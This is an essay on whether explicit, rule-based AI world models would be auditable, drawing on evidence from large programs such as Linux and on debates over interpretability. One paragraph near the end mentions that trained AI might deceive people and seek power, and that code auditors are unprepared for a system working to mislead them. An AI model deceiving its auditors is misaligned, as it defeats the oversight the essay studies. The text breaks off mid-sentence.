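# What Large Software Codebases Show About the Value of Explicit, Readable Systems

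## Explicit systems and the questions an auditor asks of them

An explicit system is one whose behavior follows from written statements that a person can read one at a time. In an ordinary computer program, these statements are lines of code. The collections of facts and rules that AI researchers began to build in the 1970s, hoping a machine could reason from them, are also explicit systems. Most current AI uses neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that a training process adjusted. No person chose any of those numbers to stand for anything. Some researchers want to build AI on explicit knowledge instead, partly because people could then audit it by reading it.

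We can test that idea on large conventional programs. People can read every line of them, yet they still go wrong, and software engineers have been recording how for about fifty years. Here, an auditor is anyone who has to judge what a system will do without having built it, such as a government inspector or a new programmer who inherits a departed colleague's code.

### One small job, written two ways

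Source code is the text that programmers write and that other software translates into instructions for the machine. Suppose a shop has a written policy on discounts: members and staff get 10 percent off, and orders of 100 dollars or more get a further 5 percent off. In the programming language Python, someone might write this:

```python
def discount(customer, order):
    percent = 0
    if customer.is_member or customer.is_staff:
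        percent = percent + 10
    if order.total > 100:
        percent = percent + 5
    return percent
```

The computer runs the lines from top to bottom. If Ana, who works at the shop, puts together a 120-dollar order, `percent` starts at 0, rises to 10 at the fourth line and to 15 at the sixth. The last line returns 15 to whichever part of the shop's software uses it.

A knowledge base is a store of written facts and rules. One that does the same job could look like this:

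```
Rule 1.  If a person is on the staff, that person is a member.
Rule 2.  If a member places an order, the order earns 10 percent off.
Rule 3.  If an order comes to more than 100 dollars, it earns 5 percent off.
Rule 4.  The discount on an order is the sum of what the order earns.
Fact 1.  Ana is on the staff.
Fact 2.  Ana has placed an order of 120 dollars.
```

This text does nothing until an inference engine, a separate program, applies the rules to reach conclusions. The engine matches Fact 1 with Rule 1 and adds a new statement to the store, that Ana is a member. With that statement and Fact 2 it can apply Rule 2, which yields 10 percent. Rule 3 yields another 5, and Rule 4 adds them up. The engine derived Ana's membership and her 15 percent discount, neither of which anybody wrote down. It also picks which rule to apply next, while in the Python version the order of the lines fixes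 the order of the steps. An auditor of the rules therefore has to know something about the engine too.

Engines for larger knowledge bases often start from a question and work backward. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give an example in the style of Cyc, a very large knowledge base of everyday common sense that Lenat founded in 1984. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the engine has to determine whether the person is smiling. It has six general rules, including that people love their children, that a daughter is one of a person's children, and that people smile when something makes them happy. The engine first assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time to look for a contradiction. It derives from two of the rules that people love their daughters, and then from the situation that this person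 loves this girl. After about half a dozen more steps it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. The logic is sound at every step, but the rules hold only by default (some parents do not smile), so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof.

### Available, understandable, foreseeable

People who call a system "readable" or "transparent" may mean that its text is available, that each statement in it makes sense, or that a reader can predict what the whole system will do. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others.

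Explicit code is not always available to an auditor. Anyone can download the source code of Linux, the operating-system kernel discussed below. But Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, keeps the code of its inference engine private, so outsiders cannot read the program that turns Cyc's rules into answers. Even public code may go unread. AI tools that search Linux for errors now go through obscure sections that people may rarely revisit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

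The other two properties have technical names. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. He suggests testing simulatability by whether a person can take the input and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Both versions of the discount rule are decomposable and simulatable. But Lipton thought that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, because human attention is limited and a sufficiently unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

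Even simulatability is weaker than what many auditors need. Working through Ana's order by hand settles what happens to Ana's order. Foreseeing the behavior of the whole requires a claim about every order, including kinds that nobody has thought of. For the discount function that is still feasible, because it contains two yes-or-no conditions, these combine in four ways, and the possible results are 0, 5, 10 and 15 percent. Each further independent condition doubles the number of combinations:

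$$\text{combinations} = 2^n$$

Twenty true-or-false conditions can combine in about a million ways, and 300 can combine in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Conditions in real programs are rarely independent, so many of these combinations can never occur, but working out which ones can is a hard problem.

### Faults, failures and specifications

The Python function above contains an error. The policy gives the extra 5 percent to orders of 100 dollars or more, but the code gives it only to orders of more than 100 dollars. A customer whose order comes to exactly 100 dollars pays 5 dollars too much.

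An error like this in a system's text is a fault, also called a defect or a bug. A failure occurs when the running system does something wrong, in this case each time someone places an order of exactly 100 dollars. A latent fault is one that nobody has discovered yet. A fault can stay latent even after it causes failures. The shop could overcharge people for years if no customer checks the sum.

A reader can tell that the line `if order.total > 100` is wrong only by checking it against the specification, a separate statement of what the system is supposed to do. The same line would be correct for a shop with a slightly different policy. Rule 3 in the knowledge base has the same fault in plain English, and many readers will have missed it. Specifications also have gaps. The shop's policy leaves open whether the 100 dollars includes sales tax, so no one can tell from it whether the program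 is right about an order that comes to 96 dollars before tax and 103 after.

To compare systems of different sizes, researchers use defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code (KLOC). A seven-line program with one fault has a defect density of about 143 per KLOC, so the measure is useful only for long programs. Because it counts only known faults, a program's defect density goes up when people look harder for them, even if the program has not changed.

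### Four audit tasks

An auditor may be trying to do at least four different things, and explicit text helps much more with some than with others. "Can an auditor understand this system?" is therefore too coarse a question to have a useful answer.

Local reading means saying what one line, rule or fact means. Almost anyone can do it in the discount example, though even there the reader relies on names. `order.total` looks like the price of the order, but Python doesn't enforce that. Larger systems take more training to read. Cyc (2021), a technology overview from the company, prints one rule in Cyc's own formal language, which means roughly that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream. The formal version has seven terms with names like `conveyor-stationary`, and a reader has to learn what position each one occupies and why. The first term begins with `FliuidFlow`, a misspelling that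 a person corrects without noticing. An inference engine would treat it as a different symbol from `FluidFlow`, so the rule would never match any fact about fluids. The error is probably only in the brochure, but it shows how a statement can be clear to a human reader and have a different meaning for the machine.

Tracing means explaining, after an event, which statements produced it. Suppose Ben, a member, orders 90 dollars' worth of goods and complains that he got 10 percent off instead of the 15 he expected. The auditor follows Ben's order through the function and finds that the condition on the third line held and the one on the fifth did not, which fully explains the discount. A knowledge base can do even better because its engine can keep a record as it runs. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc produces a complete step-by-step trace behind each argument, with the origin of every fact and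 rule it used. Tracing is comparatively easy because the event is given, so the auditor has only one path through the text to follow.

In fault search, the auditor has no event to start from because she is looking for errors that have not yet been noticed. She needs the specification, and she has to think of a case that would expose a problem. If she tested the discount function on orders of 50, 90, 120 and 500 dollars, she would see the right answer every time. To find the fault, she has to test an order of exactly 100 dollars, or compare the code with the policy word by word and notice the words "or more".

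Prediction is the task of saying what the whole system will do in cases that nobody has seen yet. The discount function alone does not settle what the shop will charge, because other code uses its result. Suppose the checkout page contains this line:

```python
order.total = order.total * (100 - discount(customer, order)) / 100
```

Local reading reveals no error in the line, which takes the discount off the price. But suppose the shop's software also runs the line again whenever a customer reloads the page. A member with an order of 108 dollars gets 15 percent off and sees a price of 91.80. When she reloads, the total is under 100 dollars, so the function returns 10 percent and the price drops to 82.62. She can keep lowering the price by reloading. The repeated discount isn't written in either piece of code. It is an emergent behavior, meaning a behavior of the whole that arises from how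 the parts interact and isn't written in any one of them.

The same thing can happen in a knowledge base. Suppose the shop's security manager, while setting up door passes, adds a fifth rule: if a person is a contractor, that person is on the staff. The rule works for door passes, but combined with Rules 1 and 2, it also gives every contractor 10 percent off. The manager had no reason to look at the discount rules and didn't, and an auditor who later reads the new rule by itself will find no mention of discounts.

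### The size of real systems

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allocates memory and processor time to programs and controls the hardware. On November 1, 2026, it had 41,605,120 lines, according to figures from the news site Phoronix in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). About 31.4 million were code, 5.0 million were comments (notes for human readers that are not executed) and 5.2 million were blank.

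The total line count depends on the counting tool. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports that four counters, run on the same copy of the kernel in June 2026, gave totals between 40.4 and 43.2 million. Most of the gap came from one tool that skips about two million lines describing hardware layouts, and Phoronix used that tool for the November figure. Including or excluding comments and blank lines affects defect density much more than the choice of tool does. The same list of faults gives a density about a third higher when divided by the November figure for code instead of the figure for all lines.

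A reader who spent ten seconds on each line of code, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 43 years to read the kernel's 31.4 million lines once. Developers added nearly half a million lines in the few weeks before November 1 alone, which would take about eight months to read at that pace. But few auditors need to read all of it. As sk points out, most of the kernel's growth is in drivers, the code for particular pieces of hardware, and much of that code stays inactive on a machine without the matching device. The core is far smaller. One of the counters that sk used also estimates the number of points where a program can take one path or another. It gave about 2.7 million for the whole kernel, compared with the two `if` statements in the discount function.

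Cyc is of a similar order of size, as far as one can compare a rule with a line of code. The Cyc overview and the company's undated website, Cyc, both give more than 25 million rules and assertions about some 1.5 million concepts. Lenat and Marcus put the number at tens of millions, nearly all of them general rules of thumb that people wrote by hand. Some of these rules replace a great many specific statements. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for each pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. Cyc's developers instead connected it to the standard biological classification and wrote one rule, which assumes that two groups have no members in common if neither falls under the other.

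This economy shortens the text but makes the system's behavior harder to survey. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's contents could generate tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could generate trillions of trillions. They also describe more than 1,100 specialized reasoning modules that take turns on a problem until they solve it or exceed their limits on time and other resources. Whether Cyc answers a given question can therefore depend on how long it has to work, and an auditor can't learn that by reading its rules about moose or mice.

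### Why programs make a useful baseline

An auditor may fail to understand a neural network for many reasons, and an obvious one is that it lacks readable parts. A conventional program doesn't have this problem. Its text is complete in the sense that the code, the inputs and the hardware determine everything the machine does. People chose most of the names in the code to mean something to other people, and in Linux they also wrote five million lines of comments. Because programs matter commercially and break often, researchers have studied them since the 1970s through counts of faults, experiments on reviewers and reports on accidents, far more than they have studied any explicit AI system.

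The phrase "written by people" needs some qualification. The AMD graphics driver alone accounts for about 6.35 million lines of Linux, and sk notes that its files defining hardware registers are mostly generated data. AI has also begun to change who writes the rest. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3, from October 2026, had contributions from a record 3,021 developers, 807 of them new to the project. *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI* (Wallen) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, attributed the record volume of changes for the next version mainly to a flood of AI-triggered work, which he welcomed. Most of the evidence on faults and reviewers predates this flood and comes from code that people wrote and other people read.

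Large programs have difficulties besides their explicitness. They are long, have thousands of authors, and run on hardware that does many things at once. An explicit AI system with tens of millions of rules would also be long, and would very likely have many authors.

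## The argument from large programs to explicit AI models

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents how things work, so that the system can predict what will happen. People use the term loosely. The AI company World Labs points out in *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) that it covers both a physics engine that accurately simulates combustion and a video model that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames. The physics engine is an explicit system because programmers wrote its equations, while the video model is a neural network that learned from examples.

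Some researchers hope for an explicit world model with a much wider scope than physics. It would hold what an AI knows about tires, tax law or office politics in statements that an auditor could read. Experience with large programs bears on this hope through a short argument:

1. An explicit AI model of the world would resemble a very large program in the respects that matter to an auditor.
2. People can read large programs line by line.
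3. Large programs still hide faults and surprise the people who made them.
4. So explicitness does not suffice for prediction.

### Why a world model might resemble a program

Large programs and explicit AI models are most obviously alike in size. In a reply to Tan Zhi Xuan in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists some facts that a model of the whole world would have to contain: tires are usually black, wearing white after Labor Day is gauche, and a certain inequality is worth trying on a certain type of math problem. Each needs exceptions. For example, some tires are white, and a muddy black tire looks brown. An explicit model of everyday life would probably contain many millions of statements, as Cyc already does.

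These statements would also interact, like the rule about contractors that changed the shop's discounts. Although a knowledge base consists mostly of claims and a program mostly of instructions, an error in either does no harm until it is used. A false claim about tires matters only when a question involves it, just as a faulty line of code matters only when the machine runs it.

People wrote most of the large programs that researchers have studied, but a machine would probably have to write an explicit world model with very broad knowledge. The names in a machine-written model wouldn't necessarily help a reader, so human-written programs should be easier to audit by reading. If people can't predict the behavior of programs that other people wrote to be read, they probably can't predict the behavior of a machine-written model of the same size. But even if everyone could understand Linux,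 they might still not understand a machine-written model.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

A single large program that people can read but not predict is enough to show that explicitness does not guarantee predictability, whatever AI turns out to be like. The further inference that explicit AI would have the same problem depends on world models resembling programs. Someone who hopes for readable AI could challenge that inference by naming something that an explicit world model would have and ordinary programs lack, such as a more orderly structure.

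Another objection is that faults survive in programs because nobody has read the relevant lines carefully, so more reading would fix the problem. Ruling this out requires finding faults that survived careful reading.

A much stronger conclusion is that explicitness helps an auditor little, so someone with the full text of an explicit system would be hardly better off than someone with a neural network of the same ability. This conclusion covers reading individual parts, tracing behavior and searching for faults, as well as prediction. Counting faults in programs cannot establish it alone, because the count doesn't measure how well auditors understand neural networks. An auditor of a 30-million-line program could miss thousands of faults and still know far more about it than anyone knows about a large neural network.

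### What the labels contribute

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth comes close to the strong conclusion. His example is a causal diagram of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses, in which arrows run from nodes for causes to nodes for their effects. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and wetness makes the sidewalk slippery. With probabilities attached, a program can use the diagram to calculate, for example, how likely it is that rain fell, given that the sidewalk is wet.

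The calculation does not use the words that make the diagram look easy to understand. As Wentworth points out, the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. Replacing "sprinkler" and the other labels with random strings would not change what the model computes.

The same is true of the shop's discount function:

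```python
def q81(a, b):
    v = 0
    if a.k3 or a.k9:
        v = v + 10
    if b.m2 > 100:
        v = v + 5
    return v
```

If a programmer makes the same replacements in the rest of the software, customers will notice no difference. A reader can still trace any input through the function and work out that the result must be 0, 5, 10 or 15, but she can't tell that the result is a discount. She also can't find the fault, because the code violates a policy about orders of 100 dollars or more and nothing in the text mentions orders.

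Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world. He thinks the proper test for an explicit model is to remove its labels and try to work out again what each part stands for. Researchers have the same job when they try to establish whether a neuron in a neural network responds robustly to trees. A node labeled "tree" could fail to track trees just as a neuron could. He writes that one could even argue we are lucky neural networks are winning, because nobody can mistake an unlabeled node for one they understand.

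In the discussion below the post, Wentworth extended his argument to large programs written by people. He noted that variables in real programs diverge from what they supposedly represent, and that many common bugs can be seen as examples of this. In the shop's checkout code, `order.total` first holds the price of the goods, then the discounted price after the discount line runs, so a reader who trusts the name will miss the change.

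Wentworth also granted that, for systems of equal size, the problem is much worse when a machine generates the system. That seems to concede much of the claim in his title, since few people claim that hand-written logic is perfectly interpretable. But a fair comparison has to be between systems with the same abilities, and nobody has hand-written a system that can do everything large neural networks do. If only a machine can produce explicit models with those abilities, those models may lack the advantages of human authorship.

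Other people in the discussion thought that Wentworth undervalued labels. In a hand-built system, "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, and an auditor can look up both connections in the code. One commenter imagined a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. A reader who knows that deciduous trees lose their leaves in autumn can predict from the code that the detector won't work in a deciduous forest in winter. Someone replied that such a detector isn't interpretable at all, because it doesn't track trees. This is partly a dispute about the word "interpretable". An auditor wants to know where the detector will fail, and she can work that out by reading the code, though this system has only one rule.

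### How much size matters

Byrnes agrees with much of Wentworth's argument but thinks the title goes too far. In a comment on the post, he supposes that some task requires N unlabeled parameters with deep learning, the method behind large neural networks, and M with probabilistic programming, in which a modeler writes a program that includes chance events. He finds it plausible that M is much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret, and Wentworth's title is wrong. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, basically neither is interpretable.

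The ratio between M and N is one to a thousand in both examples, so the ratio can't explain the difference. What changes is whether the smaller system is within human reach. If T is the largest number of unlabeled parts that a person can make sense of, the explicit system has a decisive advantage when

$$M \le T < N$$

When both numbers are far above T, it may have some advantage, but not enough to make the system understandable. Nobody has measured T, which surely varies with the task. An auditor may need to look at only a few dozen parts of a trillion-part system to explain one event, but predicting what the system will do in general could involve nearly all of them.

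A reply to Byrnes questions whether M would be much smaller than N. It argues that flexible probabilistic programs generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. They can work with far fewer only if people understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in physics experiments, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn. Neither condition holds for most of what people know about everyday life.

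Byrnes later made a similar comparison between a neural network with 100 million parameters that classifies images and an imaginary Python program that does the same with 5 million lines of code and a million nonsense names. He thought the program would be less inscrutable, but not by a huge margin. Linux has about six times as many lines, but most of its names mean something, an advantage that a machine-written program might lack. Byrnes suggested replacing Wentworth's title with the claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too," which is close to the weak conclusion.

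### What structure rules out

Counting a system's parts ignores how they fit together. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that any structure that limits how an AI thinks leaves less for an auditor to inspect. A system that uses a causal diagram gets its answers from a standard procedure that combines many local constraints, and its builders know this from the start. A neural network can carry out almost any computation. If researchers took one apart and discovered that it was running a standard inference procedure on an enormous unlabeled causal diagram, they would regard this as a huge advance, even if they couldn't make sense of the diagram.

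A reply partly accepted the argument. It noted that without the inference procedure, a causal diagram and a neural network have much the same structure, since both are circuits that restrict which parts can directly affect each other. The benefit therefore comes mainly from knowing the inference procedure.

Programmers benefit from structure in a similar way. Even with the names in the discount function scrambled, a reader can see that it calls no other function and, under Python's ordinary rules, changes nothing outside itself. An auditor who doesn't know what the function is for can still rule out that it charges anyone's credit card. Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, distinguishes this structural interpretability from naming interpretability. Xuan concedes that methods that have computers write programs often produce uninformative names, but the programs tend to have a sensible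 structure because researchers design the set from which the computer can choose.

Byrnes doubts that explicit models will stay interpretable as they grow. He readily accepts that a small model of how people write letters by hand is structurally interpretable. But a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated, and he worries that no one could understand its structure. He also wonders how a machine could find English names for the intuitions a leading physicist uses to think about mathematics.

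### Simulators as counterexamples

Also in response to Wentworth, the writer gwern proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Xuan answered with three large programs. The Unity game engine is a configurable model of the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates the spread of epidemics through whole societies. Xuan considers such programs far more interpretable and useful than learned neural models, even if they are too complex for any one person to understand.

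These examples are strong evidence against the strong conclusion. An engineer who wants to know how a renderer handles reflections can find the code that computes them, read it and change it. Nobody can do that reliably in a neural network that generates video. But the examples don't count against the weak conclusion. Game engines and renderers are also large programs, so they too may contain hidden faults, and xuan's remark that they can exceed any individual's understanding is close to the weak conclusion itself.

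These simulators are also easier cases than a general world model would be. Scientists had already worked out theories of mechanics, optics and the spread of disease before anyone wrote them, so programmers could organize the code around concepts that specialists shared, but there is no comparable theory of office politics. Xuan instead sees the difficulty as getting machines to build such models the way people do, and describes the methods for doing this as still in their infancy.

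Byrnes agreed that gwern had exaggerated, since even the small handwriting model is useful. He would say instead that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to suffice for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do. He added that xuan kept comparing explicit models with neural networks, while he wanted to discuss whether people would be able to interpret either. Byrnes and xuan could both be right, because explicit models may be much better than neural networks and still not good enough for an auditor who has to approve one.

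### Reading a world model like a codebase

Byrnes treats the comparison with large programs as a warning, but Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, finds the difficulty it implies acceptable. His *Research Agenda* (2025) aims to develop a process that outputs a powerful world model in symbolic form. He expects that interpreting the result would be like having to "understand a vast complex codebase" while also learning new physics from a textbook. Both are hard work, but people know how to do them. He considers this astronomically easier than deriving new scientific paradigms from scratch, which he thinks the problem currently requires.

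Ruthenis starts with how people understand complicated things despite a small working memory. They use chunking, which means they break a thing into parts, understand each part, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts. Biologists do this with cells, tissues and organs, and programmers do it with functions and modules. People also reason from the whole down to a single part. For example, someone can work out how the state of the economy will affect one company without working out its effects on every other company. Ruthenis infers that the world itself can be described in locally simple steps, meaning that each step is simple to someone who has grasped the earlier ones.

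To find such a description, Ruthenis would use compression, searching for the shortest text from which a computer could reconstruct a large body of data exactly, with length measured in a language people can read, such as Python. Repetition would make the text longer, so the shortest version should state shared information once, at a high level, and refer to it from lower levels. It should also avoid opaque neural networks, because each parameter would add to the length. A reader could start anywhere, trace a term back through its definitions to ordinary Python, and then work forward, learning new terms along the way. Ruthenis does expect some mess, including code golf, which makes code as short as possible at the expense of clarity.

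Several commenters on the post had doubts. One, a researcher who works on inferring programs from data, thought the plan seemed to require a revolution in that field, or even a complete solution to it, and couldn't see its advantage over existing work, including Cyc. Another cited a theorem published in 2006 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. It states that a computable predictor that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The theorem supports expecting a very general model to be long, but a long model isn't necessarily unreadable.

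Experience with programs also suggests that simple parts can cause trouble when they work together, as the two pieces of code behind the shop's repeated discount did. Locally simple steps help a reader understand each statement and learn the statements in a sensible order, but they may not prevent this trouble. Compression might even make it more common, because a text that states everything only once has to use each statement in many places. The shop's contractors, for example, got their discount because the rules for door passes and the rules for prices shared the word "staff."

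Ruthenis has a possible answer. He assumes that the low-level parts of natural systems are independent of each other given the high-level state, which would limit how one part of the model could disturb another. Ordinary programs come with no such guarantee, so this could be the orderly structure that distinguishes a world model from them. It remains a conjecture about the world and about what compression would find in it. His proposal depends heavily on it, because he expects people to be able to understand the whole finished model and wants to verify its safety by reading it before anyone runs it. The auditor would have to find faults and predict behavior with no events to trace.

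### What people program in

Discussions of AI often use ordinary software as a reassuring contrast. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that when a video game character says a line of dialogue or a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, the programs do these things "because a human specifically programmed them in." But when a generative AI system summarizes a financial document, he writes, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who often says that such systems are "grown more than they are built."

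Both of Amodei's software examples are features that somebody wanted, but software also does things that nobody intended. People wrote every line of the code that lets the shop's customer lower her price by reloading the page, but nobody deliberately programmed in the repeated discount. Because people wrote the code, an engineer who sees this happen can find the responsible lines and explain it in full, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Researchers can't yet do this reliably for a mistake by a large neural network. Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That may well be right about the difficulty of tracing a behavior to its cause, but large programs are at least a partial precedent for the difficulty of predicting behavior.

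Amodei also warns that training might lead AI systems to deceive people and seek power, which he does not expect of conventional software. This limits the comparison, because auditors of conventional code mostly look for honest mistakes. Their record may be a poor guide to how they would do against a system that works to mislead them.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Nobody has built an explicit world model of the scope Ruthenis envisions, so evidence that such a model would resemble a large program has to come from the most similar systems built so far, which are older rule-based systems. Few people dispute that large programs can be read line by line, at least where the owner makes the code available.

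To test whether readable programs contain hidden faults, researchers can count the faults in a released program and measure how long each one went unnoticed. Experiments with code reviewers then help to show whether careful readers missed the faults or no one had read the code carefully.

One step in the argument goes from hidden faults to the failure of prediction. Accidents are evidence about this step, especially those in which each component worked as intended, because reading the components more carefully would not have prevented them. Formal proofs, which establish mathematically that a program meets its specification, are evidence about the same step because they show prediction succeeding. When a proof succeeds, someone has predicted an aspect of the program's behavior for every case the proof covers, and we can examine what they needed besides the program's text.

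Judging the strong conclusion requires knowing what people and machines can do only with explicit text. The relevant evidence is how well they trace and repair failures in code and search for unnoticed faults.

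## How many faults readable programs contain, and how long they last

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how many faults large programs contain, usually as defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code (KLOC). Both counts are less reliable than they look. Hatton (2017) notes in *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* that line counts depend on layout, so two programmers can spread the same instructions over different numbers of lines. Faults are harder to count. Two pieces of code in different places may cause a problem only in combination, and Hatton doubts that anyone will ever settle whether that is one fault or two. With the shop's repeated discount, for example, one engineer might blame the line that applies the discount, another might blame the code that runs it again after a reload, and a third might count both.

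*A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) explains how faults were counted in five releases of Ericsson software that runs mobile telephone exchanges. When a late test failed, testers filed a report against a module, a self-contained unit of the program. One fault can cause many failures, so the researchers removed duplicate reports. They also removed reports that were still open or did not call for a change to the code. If a failure had causes in several places, they counted each place as a fault. They included only new or changed modules with at least one reported fault, which makes the fault density higher than it would be for the whole system. These choices are defensible, but another team could make different ones and get a different density for the same program.

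The count includes only faults that somebody found, which is a more serious problem that better definitions would not solve. A density of 1 per KLOC could come from a program with one fault per thousand lines whose testers found them all, or from a program with ten whose testers found a tenth of them. Hatton says that a low count can come from either a very good system or very poor testing.

*Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (Alenezi and Abunadi, 2015) compared eight widely used open-source programs written in Java. The text editor jEdit had 12 known bugs in about 202,000 lines, or 0.06 per thousand lines. Xerces, which other programs use to read files in a common data format, had 1,596 in about 141,000 lines, or 11.30 per thousand. These densities differ by a factor of nearly 200. The paper treats a low density as a sign of quality, and jEdit may well be the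 better program, but some of the difference could come from how many people reported bugs and how carefully.

### Faults before and after release

The broadest survey of fault densities, *An Overview of Software Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012), drew on 57 studies published between 1992 and 2010. The average was 7.47 faults per thousand lines of code across 109 projects, and 5.9 for projects in Java. But the survey does not consistently separate faults that testers found before release from those found later. The difference matters to an auditor of a finished program, because developers will have fixed most of the faults that testing revealed.

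In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) counted the faults found before release separately from those found afterwards. They studied two successive releases of a large telephone-switching system, with 1,669 faults in the modules they sampled from the earlier release and 3,646 in those from the later one. Testers found about 6 faults per thousand lines of code before each release. Tests at customers' sites and the first year of use revealed another 0.27 per thousand lines in the earlier release and 0.63 in the later one. Galinac Grbac and colleagues, who repeated the study on newer software, list these figures with their own and those from a previous replication by Andersson and Runeson.

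A more recent measurement comes from the French software company Dassault Systèmes. Jawish, Evrard and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm-driven Development*, describe a method in which developers draw a flowchart of every path through a feature before they write it, then derive tests from the flowchart. Over four years, one team wrote 22,444 lines this way. Testers found 110 faults, and users reported 2 after release:

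$$\frac{110}{22.444} \approx 4.90 \text{ per KLOC} \qquad \frac{2}{22.444} \approx 0.089 \text{ per KLOC}$$

The company was assessing its own method, and the later figure rests on only two faults, so one more report would have raised it by half. One fault came from a rare case the developers had left out of their flowcharts, and the other from a configuration problem they could not reproduce in their test environment. The team had checked the code carefully against its specification, but the specification did not cover everything that happened in use.

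| System | Releases or projects | Faults per KLOC before release | Faults per KLOC after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone switching (2000) | 2 | 5.97 to 6.09 | 0.27 to 0.63 |
| Consumer telecom products (2007) | 3 | 0.60 to 1.70 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Mobile telephone exchanges (2013) | 5 | 1.06 to 3.47 | 0.20 to 0.83 |
| Java cloud service (2026) | 1 | 4.90 | 0.089 |

The figures cover different periods after release. Those from 2013, for example, count only faults found in tests at customers' sites, not in normal use, so they are too low. Still, in every system, most of the known faults were found before release and some remained afterward.

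Even a low fault density means many faults in a large program. A million lines would contain 100 known faults at 0.1 per KLOC, 1,000 at 1 per KLOC and 5,000 at 5 per KLOC. For the 31.4 million lines of code in Linux, the same densities would give about 3,100, 31,400 and 157,000. At 0.1 per KLOC, or one fault in every 10,000 lines, an auditor who spent ten seconds on each line would read for about 28 hours per fault, if she recognized every fault she saw.

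Faults cluster, so a programmer looking for them could save time if she knew where to look. In the telephone and telecom systems, the fifth of the modules with the most faults contained between 60 and 80 percent of those that testers found before release. In the first release that Fenton and Ohlsson studied, a tenth of the modules, with 12 percent of the code, contained every fault that appeared after release. But these modules are hard to identify in advance, and length is a weak guide. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.37 between a module's length and its number of faults, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

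### Why a count does not predict failures

Some faults cause a failure every day and others almost never do. If each fault in a program causes failures at its own rate, and the faults do not affect each other, the program as a whole fails at the sum of these rates:

$$\text{failures per year} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about once in five years. A program with a single fault that causes a failure every day would fail more than 1,800 times as often.

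A failure that occurs once in 5,000 years on one machine will occur about twice a year if 10,000 machines run the program all the time. The rate also depends on how people use the program. The fault in the shop's discount function affects only orders of exactly 100 dollars, so it would never cause a failure in a shop whose only product costs 30 dollars. The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how dangerous a vulnerability is, because an attacker can deliberately create the rare conditions that trigger it.

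In the two releases that Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93 and 77 percent of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterward. A high fault count during testing was therefore not a reliable sign that a module would cause trouble later, possibly because testers had worked hardest on these modules and removed their faults.

Neither replication confirmed this. Andersson and Runeson found that only 36, 29 and 13 percent of the early faults in their three projects were in modules with no later faults. For the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the range was 2 to 26 percent. So in the newer systems, modules with many faults before release tended to have more afterward too. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no data on faults from normal use, but they point out that such faults could only have lowered their percentages.

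The disagreement may come from differences in the amount of testing, which the original study and its first replication had no data on. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite another group that found contradictory patterns in two successive projects, even though the same experienced developers had worked on both with the same tools. That group attributed the difference to how much effort had gone into reviews and tests. An auditor who has only a list of known faults therefore can't tell whether a long list reflects a bad module or thorough testing.

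### The limits of testing

An auditor could instead run the program for a long time and count failures rather than faults. This works well for modest standards of reliability, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that it takes impossibly long for very high ones.

Their best-known example is a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The figure sounds excessive, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a one in ten chance of such a failure from each system that only just met it. Suppose that a critical program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Suppose also that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, and that the tester considered all rates equally plausible beforehand. The probability that the program will run for a further $t$ hours without failing is then

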